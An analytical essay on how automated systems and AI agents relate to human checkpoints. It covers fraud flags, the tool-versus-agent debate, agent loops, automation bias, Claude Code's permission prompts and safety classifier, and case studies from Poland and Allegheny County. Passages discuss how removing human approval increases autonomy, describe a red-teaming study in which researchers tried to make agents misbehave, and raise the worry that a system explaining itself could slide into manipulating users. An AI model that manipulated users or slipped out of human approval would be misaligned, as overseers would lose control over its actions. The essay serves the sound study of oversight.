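The UK Home Office uses a tool to decide which planned marriages and civil partnerships to investigate as possible shams. The tool is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, and it marks some couples' cases "red". An article published by the Legal Action Group describes the years that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, spent trying to find out how the tool worked. The Home Office's equality assessment listed eight criteria, but the charity could read only two, the couple's age difference and their shared travel arrangements.

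The assessment also seemed to indicate that officials did not manually review every red case before an investigation began. In early 2023, the Home Office told the charity that manual review had been mandatory for every red case since "at least the end of 2021". If both accounts are accurate, a red mark could once start an investigation without anyone's approval, and later it needed an official's decision. The tool also went from eight criteria to six, but that change alone couldn't have shown whether a person now had to review a red case before an investigation began.

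Mandatory review guarantees coverage of the red cases. To judge responsiveness, an outsider would also want to know how many red cases officials decline to investigate and whether they see the reasons a case was marked red.

If a fraud flag can only open an investigation, not freeze a benefit, a false flag does less harm, but it still does some. SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government records to pick out people for fraud investigations. According to Biber, the Hague District Court found in 2020 that SyRI's risk reports significantly affected people's private lives, even though the reports had no legal effect.

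### Holds that a machine can place first

Card fraud is the best case for letting software act before a person does, because a thief can spend money from a stolen card within seconds, before an investigator could read the file. The bank must therefore decide in advance whether suspicious payments go through or wait. Either way, the first outcome takes effect without a human decision on the case, even if a reviewer looks at it an hour later.

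A hold can be worthwhile even if most holds are mistakes. The detector in the benefits example raises 4.4 wrong flags for every right one. If a card detector had the same ratio, holding flagged payments would make sense whenever letting a fraudulent payment through did more than 4.4 times as much harm as delaying an honest one. Losing $500 is far more than 4.4 times as bad as having to answer a text message. But if an honest claimant can't pay her rent because the agency withholds $1,200, the harm to her may well exceed the $1,200 that the agency would lose to a fraudster, so the same ratio can justify holding a card payment but not freezing a benefit.

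This argument assumes that the customer can quickly undo the hold. She confirms the payment by text and tries again, or she uses another card. If she doesn't see the message, her payment fails, but the bank doesn't record a finding of fraud against her. A benefits agency could do something similar by making its freezes expire after a few days unless an official decides to extend them, so that payments resume even if neither the recipient nor the agency does anything.

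Uber's temporary suspensions were harder to undo. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, worked on the case and reported in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud with no human intervention. The case concerned incidents from 2018 to 2022, including some in which Uber's systems flagged drivers as having taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company plans to appeal.

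If Uber's reply is true, its software could suspend a driver by itself but could not permanently remove him for fraud. Even so, a driver suspended on Monday and reinstated on Thursday loses the fares he would have earned in between. To fully reverse the suspension, Uber would have to pay him for those days.

A hold on payment with no time limit can become a refusal that nobody decided on. Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to state auditors' findings reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of these claims may have been fraudulent, but for an honest claimant, an investigation that stayed open had the same effect on income as a rejection.

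Even a formal reversal may not reach every program that acted on the flag. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) quotes a claimant who said the agency had found her "non-fraudulent". The state was still taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an alleged debt of almost $2,600, and had already intercepted a $614 tax refund. If her account is right, clearing her of fraud neither canceled the debt nor stopped the collections.

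## Do tools chained together make an agent?

A CV ranker and a fraud detector only supply information, and the harm comes from what people or other programs do with it. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long disputed whether far more capable AI could also be limited to supplying information.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such "tool AI" in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worried about computers vastly more intelligent than people. The institute expected such a computer to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and hoped to find one that was safe to maximise. Karnofsky objected that the computer need not act at all. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, ask for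 another or ignore it.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step, calculating which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas the agent's second instruction is "Execute Action A". Programmers can choose either second step if they can separate it from the calculation, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software. He also saw no reason for a tool to mislead its user, since none of its instructions is to get the action carried out.

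Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that summarising for a person is harder than it sounds. A driver can compare a suggested route with what she knows of the roads, but if a system suggests a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, even experts may be unable to tell whether it will work. If its designers then told it to pick whichever explanation gives the user the most accurate beliefs, it would already be choosing actions, in this case words, by their effects on a person. A small mistake in defining the intended effect could turn explanation into manipulation.

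In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) suggests that a system could judge each option by what would happen if the client took it, and get no credit for persuading the client to take it. The system can then offer several options with their costs and risks. Drexler admits that competition may still favour systems whose messages are more appealing than useful.

Even a perfectly honest tool does not determine who or what acts on its suggestions. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the argument, wrote, "Tools can be used to build agents."

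### From a proposal to an action

Suppose a tenant tells her housing association that her boiler has stopped working. The association has a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and it wants the model to arrange a repair. A short program, the runner, connects the model to a directory of engineers, a booking service and a messaging service. It works in a loop:

1. The runner sends the model the tenant's message, a list of the available tools and a record of everything done so far.
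2. The model writes a proposed action, such as a search for heating engineers who are free this week.
3. The runner carries out the proposal by calling the right tool.
4. The runner adds the result to the record, in this case three engineers and their prices.
5. The runner applies a stopping test. Unless the model has written "done" or the loop has reached a limit of, say, 20 rounds, it goes back to step 1.

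In the second round the model proposes booking the cheapest engineer for Tuesday at £140, and the runner books him. In the third round the model proposes a message to the tenant, and in the fourth it writes "done".

The human decision disappears at step 3. The association could have the runner show each proposal to a housing officer and wait for her click. The model would then be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. A programmer can take the officer out of the process by deleting the wait, without changing the model or its instructions. If the officer would have approved every proposal, the model receives and produces the same text in both versions.

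Feng and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the research and opens the reports, while the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand. By the third level, the agent plans and does the reading, and the user can comment on its work but can't take over.

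Step 4 returns the result to the model. Without this step, the runner could still book an engineer with nobody's approval, but the model would not receive the news that the engineer had cancelled. The association can therefore choose separately whether a person approves actions and whether the system can respond to the results of those actions.

| | Results don't return to the model | Results return to the model |
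|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Advice, such as a route on a map | An assistant that asks before acting |
| A program carries out each action | Fixed automation, such as the refund desk | An agent running unattended |

### The cost of waiting for a click

The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will keep removing the wait for approval because it slows the work. Suppose the boiler repair takes six rounds of ten seconds each, and the officer takes five minutes to notice and approve each proposal. The job takes 31 minutes, 30 of them spent waiting for her. Removing the officer would save 30 minutes, while an infinitely fast model would save only one. In general, if approval takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the job more than 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading program in which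 a human overseer accounts for half the delay, so no improvement to the program can more than double the overall speed.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where each player is a person working with a chess program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players let the program do most of the play but still contributed a lot by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

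But an organisation can get most of the time savings without removing every approval. If the officer approves only the booking, which commits the association's money, the boiler job takes six minutes instead of 31. Drexler adds that speed matters most in what he calls tactical actions, such as steering a vehicle or launching a defensive missile. For strategic decisions, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer a leader several excellent options. This is a good reason to expect generals and chief executives to keep their authority. It applies less strongly to decisions about benefits claimants or tenants, because an agency makes thousands of them, and the expense comes more from the number of approvals than from the urgency of any one.

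Gwern's second argument is that a system which can act will also become more intelligent. It can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a hard question and which experiment to run next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate.

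The proof is sound but limited in scope, because many of the actions that Gwern lists take place inside a computer. For example, a model can decide to look more closely at one corner of an X-ray without treating the patient. The argument therefore supports letting a system choose its own searches and calculations, but gives much less support for letting it spend money or cancel benefits. Karnofsky had already allowed a tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. He also suggested that its makers could gradually let it skip particular human reviews of data collection once those steps had proved reliable. The same reasoning could justify removing the housing officer after 500 bookings without a mistake, although Karnofsky was not proposing that.

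Advice can also have effects that nobody chose. Gwern points out that navigation apps change the traffic they report on, because so many drivers follow their suggestions. Together, drivers can fill a side street with cars, though each is free to ignore the app and none decided on that result. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure toward agents to remain.

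### General ability without a single agent

Drexler argues that very capable AI need not be a single agent with goals of its own. People value AI for particular services, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. Each service can have a limited task, budget and duration. A translation system may need broad knowledge of history and chemistry, but it turns one text into another and then stops. If one of the services develops new services, the collection can eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS.

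Drexler argues that a collection of services need not behave like one large agent, even if every service is perfectly rational. Suppose the housing association ranks engineers A, B and C by majority vote of three services. The price service ranks them A-B-C, the speed service B-C-A, and the ratings service C-A-B. Two services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. No utility function can represent that pattern, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Drexler also considers disagreement between services useful, because one can propose a plan and another can criticise it.

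This is a strong reply to the assumption that a group of AI systems must share a single goal, but it has little bearing on whether a person decides the case. If the association adds a rule that breaks the tie by choosing A, the runner will book engineer A without asking anyone. The refund desk would fit Drexler's model very well, since every part has a narrow task and none pursues a long-term plan.

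Drexler doesn't treat the model as a guarantee of safety. He accepts that people could combine services into a general agent, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019) raises a dilemma for this model. The more powerful a service is, the harder it is to ensure that it is safe by itself, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. A service that only finds free appointments is easy to check, but somebody has to connect it to dozens of others to run a repairs department. A service that could run the whole department would need far less coordination but far more checking. Drexler's answer relies on the extra checks that separate parts allow, such as testing them individually and having them review each other's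 work. Theory alone can't settle how much those checks reduce efficiency.

### Agent or automation

One could call the boiler system an agent because it pursues a repair through several steps, or automation because it is a fixed model inside a simple loop. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a helpful causal definition, roughly that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently.

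Suppose a faulty update swaps two commands in the booking service, so that "book" cancels an appointment and "cancel" makes one.

| System | What changes | Does it choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | Its payments start going to the wrong customers | No, it keeps paying every claim that scores above 0.8 |
| Model alone, called once | The commands are swapped, but its input is the same | No, it still writes "book" |
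| Model alone, called once | The commands are swapped, and its input explains this | Probably, it writes "cancel" |
| Model in the loop | The commands are swapped, and the first result reads "appointment cancelled" | Probably, it investigates or tries another command |

Feedback alone isn't enough to pass the test. A thermostat receives the room temperature, but if an electrician connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would still turn the air conditioner on when the room was cold. The boiler system differs because the model can work out from the result that "book" no longer does what it used to.

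A sceptic could object that the loop's policy hasn't changed either, because the model's internal settings are the same as before and would always have produced a new attempt after the words "appointment cancelled". The objection is correct if "policy" means the complete rule that links every possible history to a next action, and only retraining could change that rule. By this stricter standard, the model and its training process pass the test together, because a developer who had trained the model with swapped commands would have ended up with a different model. Even the refund desk passes if it includes a manager who notices the misdirected payments and turns it off. The answer therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary and how long one gives the system to adapt.

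For a single repair, the most natural boundary is around the model, the runner and the tools. Within that boundary, the boiler system behaves as an agent. The booking service alone doesn't, and neither does the model when it gets no information about the swap. The system would still behave as an agent if the officer's click were restored, because it would still propose a different command after the first failure. The click affects only the system's autonomy, and a system can have autonomy without being an agent, as the refund desk does.

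An assessor could run this test on a copy of the system by changing how a tool behaves and observing what the system does next. She would need the connected system because the model alone receives no feedback on the effects of its proposals.

### Two systems with the same layout

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at ExxonMobil whose overall structures look similar. In each, a supervisor program passes a person's request to specialised sub-agents.

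The first system is a copilot for oil and gas engineers, who review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It has specialists for database queries, operating procedures, engineering drawings, signs of equipment failure, sensor readings and equipment sizing. The supervisor sends each question to the right specialist and returns the answer. The second system maintains data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to fix gaps in the data, the supervisor has one sub-agent detect the gaps and another diagnose the cause from the logs, then starts a job to repair the data.

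| | Energy copilot | Data-engineering system |
|---|---|---|
| How the supervisor handles a request | Sends it to one specialist | Links detection, diagnosis and repair |
| Capability rating | C3 | C4 |
| Permitted autonomy | A2, advice only | A3, action under supervision |
| Can people check the output independently? | No, they need engineering judgement | Yes, against the correct data |
| Can people undo the action? | Largely not | Yes, in most cases |

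Zheng and colleagues rate each data-engineering sub-agent C3 by itself but the whole system C4, because it breaks a goal into parts and uses one sub-agent's findings to direct the next. The higher rating comes from how the supervisor connects the sub-agents. Their number doesn't explain it, since the copilot covers six specialist areas and the data system has only four sub-agents. If the copilot's supervisor used a failure signal to request a new equipment size and then drafted a repair plan, the copilot might also deserve C4 with the same specialists.

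The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled experiment. The two systems differ in their tools as well as their connections. The copilot's specialists also have no separate ratings, and the company rated its own products.

The capability rating also doesn't determine how much the system is allowed to do on its own. ExxonMobil could run the data system at A2, with staff carrying out the repairs it recommends, and the system would still be C4. The company lets it act under supervision because people can check its output and reverse its repairs. The company does not allow A4 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data. That risk somewhat weakens the claim that repairs are reversible, since Zheng and colleagues mention errors that lower data quality silently, which people can't reverse until they notice them.

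They also keep each sub-agent's reasoning to three or four steps, since language models are less reliable over longer chains. Connecting the sub-agents makes the chain long again. If every step were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, a four-step sub-agent would succeed 81% of the time, and a chain of three such sub-agents would succeed 54%. Checking the detected gap against the correct data before starting the diagnosis would keep some of those errors from spreading.

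### The old positions in 2026

By 2026 agents, alone and in teams, were completing long tasks that earlier systems could only advise on, especially in software. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the calculation from the action. In a typical agent, a model still writes a proposal and other software executes it. He was less right to expect that the most capable AI would therefore stay in tool mode by default. He thought a programmer who let a powerful AI act before it had proved safe would be defying conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", but letting models act became a selling point.

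OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can connect a model to chat, email, memory and a command line. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used it to run six agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. By default, OpenClaw prompts an agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, so no person has to start the loop. An agent can edit its own checklist, so it could set itself new tasks indefinitely.

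The agents almost never did so. They readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and people initiated most of their actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, which may be part of the reason, but Shapira and colleagues saw no change after fixing the software. One agent did set up an email account almost unaided over several hours, researching providers and correcting its own mistakes.

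This result qualifies the claim that the model need not change. Deleting the officer's click removes a required human decision, but a model that pauses for confirmation ("Shall I book him?") brings a person back into the decision. Two systems with identical tools and connection rules could therefore differ in autonomy because one model pauses more often. The agents ran on models from early 2026, so newer ones may well pause less.

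Gwern's prediction fits software development better than it fits heavy industry. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A1 to A3, and both of their systems run one level below the highest their capability would allow. Most of the systems that Zhao and colleagues audited likewise made no changes themselves. This is weak evidence against Gwern's prediction, because Gwern expected fear of rare disasters to hold agents back, and an oil company has obvious reasons to fear them.

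Many of these deployments resemble Drexler's services, with a coordinator and bounded specialists. But Drexler expected specialisation to limit what each part could do. In his example, an efficient translation system could never plan a vehicle's path. Today the same general model can serve as coordinator, translator and route planner under different instructions, and four of the six agents that Shapira and colleagues ran shared one model. A component labelled "log analysis" may therefore be able to do far more than analyse logs. If so, only its instructions and permissions keep it to that job, and its owner can change both quickly.

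## Does a human checkpoint keep the pipeline from being autonomous?

A human checkpoint doesn't by itself determine how autonomous a pipeline is. If the housing association restores the officer's click, every booking will formally require a human decision, but an officer who approves every proposal within two seconds only slows the pipeline down.

### What a reviewer needs

The officer has to see each proposal before the engineer sets off, with enough time to think about it. She also needs information beyond the recommendation. If her screen shows only "Engineer A, Tuesday, £140", she can't know that the tenant works on Tuesdays or that engineer A left the last boiler leaking, so she has to either agree or guess.

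The officer must have the authority to refuse a booking, and refusing must not bring her more work or blame than approving. Suppose every refusal requires a written explanation and goes on a list that her manager reads, while an approval takes one click. She has to answer for refusing a good booking, but if she approves a bad one, she can point out that the system recommended it. She will then often approve even when she has doubts.

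These conditions make good review possible but don't guarantee it, because of automation bias. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, report that the bias affects experts as much as novices, despite rigorous training. The bias also seems to get worse as automation improves and leaves the person with less to do.

A checkpoint's effect also depends on how far the machine has taken the decision before a person gets involved. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments in which people worked with more and less automated versions of a system. On a scale from −1 to +1, the degree of automation had an average rank correlation of +0.51 with performance while the machine worked, and −0.34 with performance after it failed and people had to take over. Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in the experiments that compared automation that only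 analysed information with automation that also selected an action. A checkpoint usually comes after the machine has selected an action, which is when people in these experiments coped worst with its failures.

The −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and most of the 18 used students. The experiments also tested whether people could take over from a machine that had stopped, whereas a reviewer has to notice that a running machine is wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. The result is a reason to take particular care when testing checkpoints that follow a recommendation, but it can't show how well any one checkpoint works.

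### How much the software still settles

As at the refund desk, the software determines a share 1 − *cr* of outcomes, where *c* is review coverage and *r* is responsiveness. This formula is an illustration, not an established metric, but it shows how small a checkpoint's influence can be. If people review 10% of cases and their own judgement determines the outcome in 40% of those, they determine 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of all outcomes, and the software determines the other 96%.

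The human share can't exceed either coverage or responsiveness. A perfect reviewer who sees 10% of cases still leaves 90% to the software, and so does a reviewer who sees every case but has a responsiveness of 10%. That is why the Amsterdam court could learn so little about Uber's reviewers from two signatures on every file. For people to settle half of all outcomes, coverage and responsiveness would both have to be about 71%, or one would have to be higher if the other were lower.

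The formula assumes that every recommendation has a clear opposite, such as paying or refusing. For a ranking or a risk score, the tester has to decide what counts as a reversal. The formula also weights every case equally. If the refund desk sends its clerk the most expensive 10% of claims, she may settle only 4% of the cases but a quarter of the money. Finally, *r* must be measured on the kind of cases people actually review and at the speed they review them, because a figure from a quiet Monday may be far too high for the week after Christmas.

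The formula makes two further assumptions that are easier to overlook. It attributes every unreviewed case to the software, even if a manager had already fixed the outcome with a simple rule. It also assumes that people influence a reviewed case only after they receive the software's recommendation. This second assumption was wrong in Poland's job centres.

### Agreement and deference

Organisations often record how many recommendations their staff override. As with dismissed fraud flags, this override rate means little without knowing how often the software is right, and even then it can mislead. If the software is right in 97% of cases, a careful reviewer who catches every mistake will override 3% of its recommendations. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random will have the same override rate, but almost all of her rejections will be mistakes.

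In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure had reached 97% by August 2026. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these high rates don't necessarily mean that users approve them without checking.

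To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

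For dangerous commands, the software determined about 86% of the outcomes even though a person reviewed every command. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over the session, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

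People also remove checkpoints that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Frequent approval requests can therefore reduce the share of actions people review, as well as how responsive they are to the requests.

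The automated check, a classifier that examines each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making it the default on most of its individual and team plans. The change makes Claude Code more autonomous, because most actions now run without a human decision. By Anthropic's figures, it also makes Claude Code safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. When it introduced the check, it conceded that someone who carefully read every prompt might do better without the classifier.

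### Reversing the recommendation

A planted error shows whether people catch one kind of mistake, while reversing the recommendation gives an estimate of how much their decisions respond to it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment, led from the University of Washington, that did almost exactly this. In each round, each of the 528 participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two white and two non-white candidates were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided the fifth had to pick either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

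Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. The advice matched common stereotypes about race and status for some participants and contradicted them for others. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, participants' choices followed the advice closely.

| Simulated AI advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants picked mostly white candidates |
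|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Reversing severely biased advice cut the share of mostly white selections from 90% to 9%. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the AI recommended, the advice determined 81% of these selections, and responsiveness was the remaining 19%. For low-status jobs, the share fell from 85% to 14%, so responsiveness by the same calculation was 29%.

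These figures don't measure how responsive recruiters are to AI advice in general. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the advice to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment couldn't test for automation bias, which is following advice that your own reading contradicts. The participants were also people recruited online rather than working recruiters, and because the jobs were imaginary, they would never have to work with whoever they picked.

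The result is still troubling for anyone who relies on recruiters to remove bias from a ranking. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, where each choice looks reasonable on its own even if the choices together favour one race. Distrusting the software didn't protect participants much either. When severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

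### The profile that counsellors rarely changed

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which affected the programmes they could apply for. About a third were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most of the help on offer. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes the tool as officially "decision support", and counsellors could change the profile it computed. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one.

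The counsellors had the authority to change a profile, but little time and a good reason not to. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The following year, 69% of the interviews took no more than four minutes, although counsellors had to enter 16 of the 24 answers themselves, which left at most 15 seconds for each. A counsellor who wanted to change a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, argues that research on oversight has focused too much on the limits of human thinking and too little on working conditions like these.

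Counsellors may have settled more than 0.58% of cases, since they may have agreed with many of the profiles and they also influenced the result before the software computed it. The form offered 22 answers to a question about what made it hard to find work, and none was homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" when the main problem was that employers wouldn't hire someone without an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score.

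A counsellor who decides on a profile first and then chooses answers to produce it has no need to override the result. 1 − *cr* would then overstate the software's share, because a test that reversed the computed profile would miss her earlier decision. But a counsellor who hurriedly ticks the nearest answer, without knowing how many points it carries, may change someone's profile without having any view on which profile is right. The ministry refused to disclose the scoring rules until a court ruled against it in 2016, so outsiders had no easy way to tell whether a counsellor had chosen the profile or changed it unknowingly.

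### Screeners who noticed the errors

The best evidence for human checkpoints comes from a software fault in a tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. The tool scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Call workers use the score, the call itself and the county's records to decide whether to send an investigator. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, partly because database searches wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

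Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent an investigator to almost 60% of those that the tool had underrated, compared with about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of an investigation, whether or not the score was correct. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited in this range, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked up real signs of danger and had not merely disagreed with the software.

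Workers were less good at correcting scores that were too high. The tool labelled the most serious calls "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they could sometimes recognise a false alarm but still investigated most of them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could only study past decisions, and most of the errors were small. They had no set of reversed scores, so nobody can calculate responsiveness from their results as one can for the hiring experiment. But their study has the advantage over the experiments of observing trained staff making decisions about real children.

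Both the Polish and Allegheny systems made it harder to disagree, but Allegheny's workers still rejected about a third of the "mandatory" labels, even though each rejection needed a supervisor. An extra step alone therefore can't explain why Polish counsellors changed so few profiles. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that Allegheny's workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, where the information was still correct. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired afterwards might never acquire the same skill, in which case a checkpoint that worked in its first year could be much weaker by its tenth.

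### Can a checkpoint make things worse?

Ben Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 laws and policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He found that few of them cite evidence that people can provide the oversight required, and most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do so reliably.

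Green's second objection is that a promise of oversight makes a bad algorithm easier to adopt. An agency that would never let a faulty system decide by itself can justify using it by saying that a person has the last word, then blame that person if something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to use such a system.

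Advice can also become a decision without any change to the software. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) describes a questionnaire that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its creator wanted to help doctors decide whom to watch more closely during treatment, not whom to refuse. But some doctors use high scores to deny or withdraw pain relief. A rule against fully automated decisions would not prevent this, because a doctor makes the final decision in each case.

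Green's evidence on American judges shows a problem other than excessive deference. Judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Their responsiveness may be high and the software's share of the outcomes low, but the results can be worse than if they had followed the recommendations. The quantity 1 − *cr* measures only who decides a case, so it can't be used to judge the quality of the decision.

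An organisation that wants any benefit from software should not aim for a checkpoint with perfect responsiveness, an *r* of 1. When Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, it upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless", which means that human judgement settled the case. But as Green points out, there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and a score meant to improve sentences must change some of them. The organisation should want reviewers who accept good advice and resist bad advice, as Allegheny's call workers partly did.

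Defenders of checkpoints can reply that most failures involve badly designed ones. Zerilli and colleagues list several possible improvements. Designers can use "cognitive forcing", which means making people pay attention, for example by asking for their own decision before they see the machine's. Warnings about a tool's low accuracy seem to have helped judges in simulated trials, and people may rely on software less blindly when they are accountable for the result. It may also matter how often a system asks for approval and what it asks about. Claude Code's users approve nearly all individual commands but reject 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but users are at least reading the plans.

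A better review procedure might let the clerks settle more cases. Suppose a refund clerk records her own decision before she sees the software's recommendation. If the two differ, a second clerk decides without seeing either. Reversing the recommendation could then change the outcome only in cases where the two clerks would have disagreed. If they would agree on 85% of claims, responsiveness is 85%, and the shop pays for a second reading only when the first clerk and the software differ. With coverage of 20%, the clerks would settle 17% of all cases, compared with 5% under the shop's original procedure. The software would still settle the other 83%, mostly because better review can't affect the 80% of cases that no clerk sees.

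Green agrees that better design, such as cognitive forcing, is promising and could help. He doubts that it can solve the problem, because organisations usually adopt an algorithm because it is more accurate than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the same difficulty. Where software is clearly better at a task, they would bar people from interfering with its output and give them the parts of the job that need empathy or judgement. That might improve decisions, but it would make those steps more autonomous.

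Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee the system, and then obtain public approval. Under such a rule, before relying on counsellors to correct wrong profiles, Poland's labour ministry would have had to find out whether they could recognise one in a four-minute interview.

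## Can the autonomy of the whole be derived from the parts in principle?

An assessor may have to judge the autonomy of a shop's refund desk from its written description, before the shop switches it on. She might have only the component labels, such as "scores claims" and "pays approved refunds", or also the rules connecting the components. The desk's autonomy could follow from the labels alone, from the components together with their connection rules, or from neither.

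Ordinary labels are not enough, since the desk with a clerk's click and the desk with a threshold have the same labels. To find out whether the rules supply the missing information, the assessor needs a way to calculate with them.

### Rules with several preconditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers such a method. The method describes a system as a set of capabilities, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile, and a set of rules. Each rule has some capabilities as preconditions and others as results, and it fires only when all its preconditions are present. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph, a graph in which an arrow can start from several points at once instead of only one.

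The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach from *A*. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains *A* and the results of every rule whose preconditions it contains. One computes it by repeatedly firing every rule whose preconditions are all present and adding the results, until nothing new appears.

Spera's example is a travel assistant that begins with two capabilities, understanding a request and reading the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. The two searches and the profile together unlock a price comparison. The comparison unlocks hotel booking, and the comparison and the visa check together unlock flight booking. After five rounds the closure contains all twelve capabilities. The last is a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and travel insurance.

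### Two safe sets that are unsafe together

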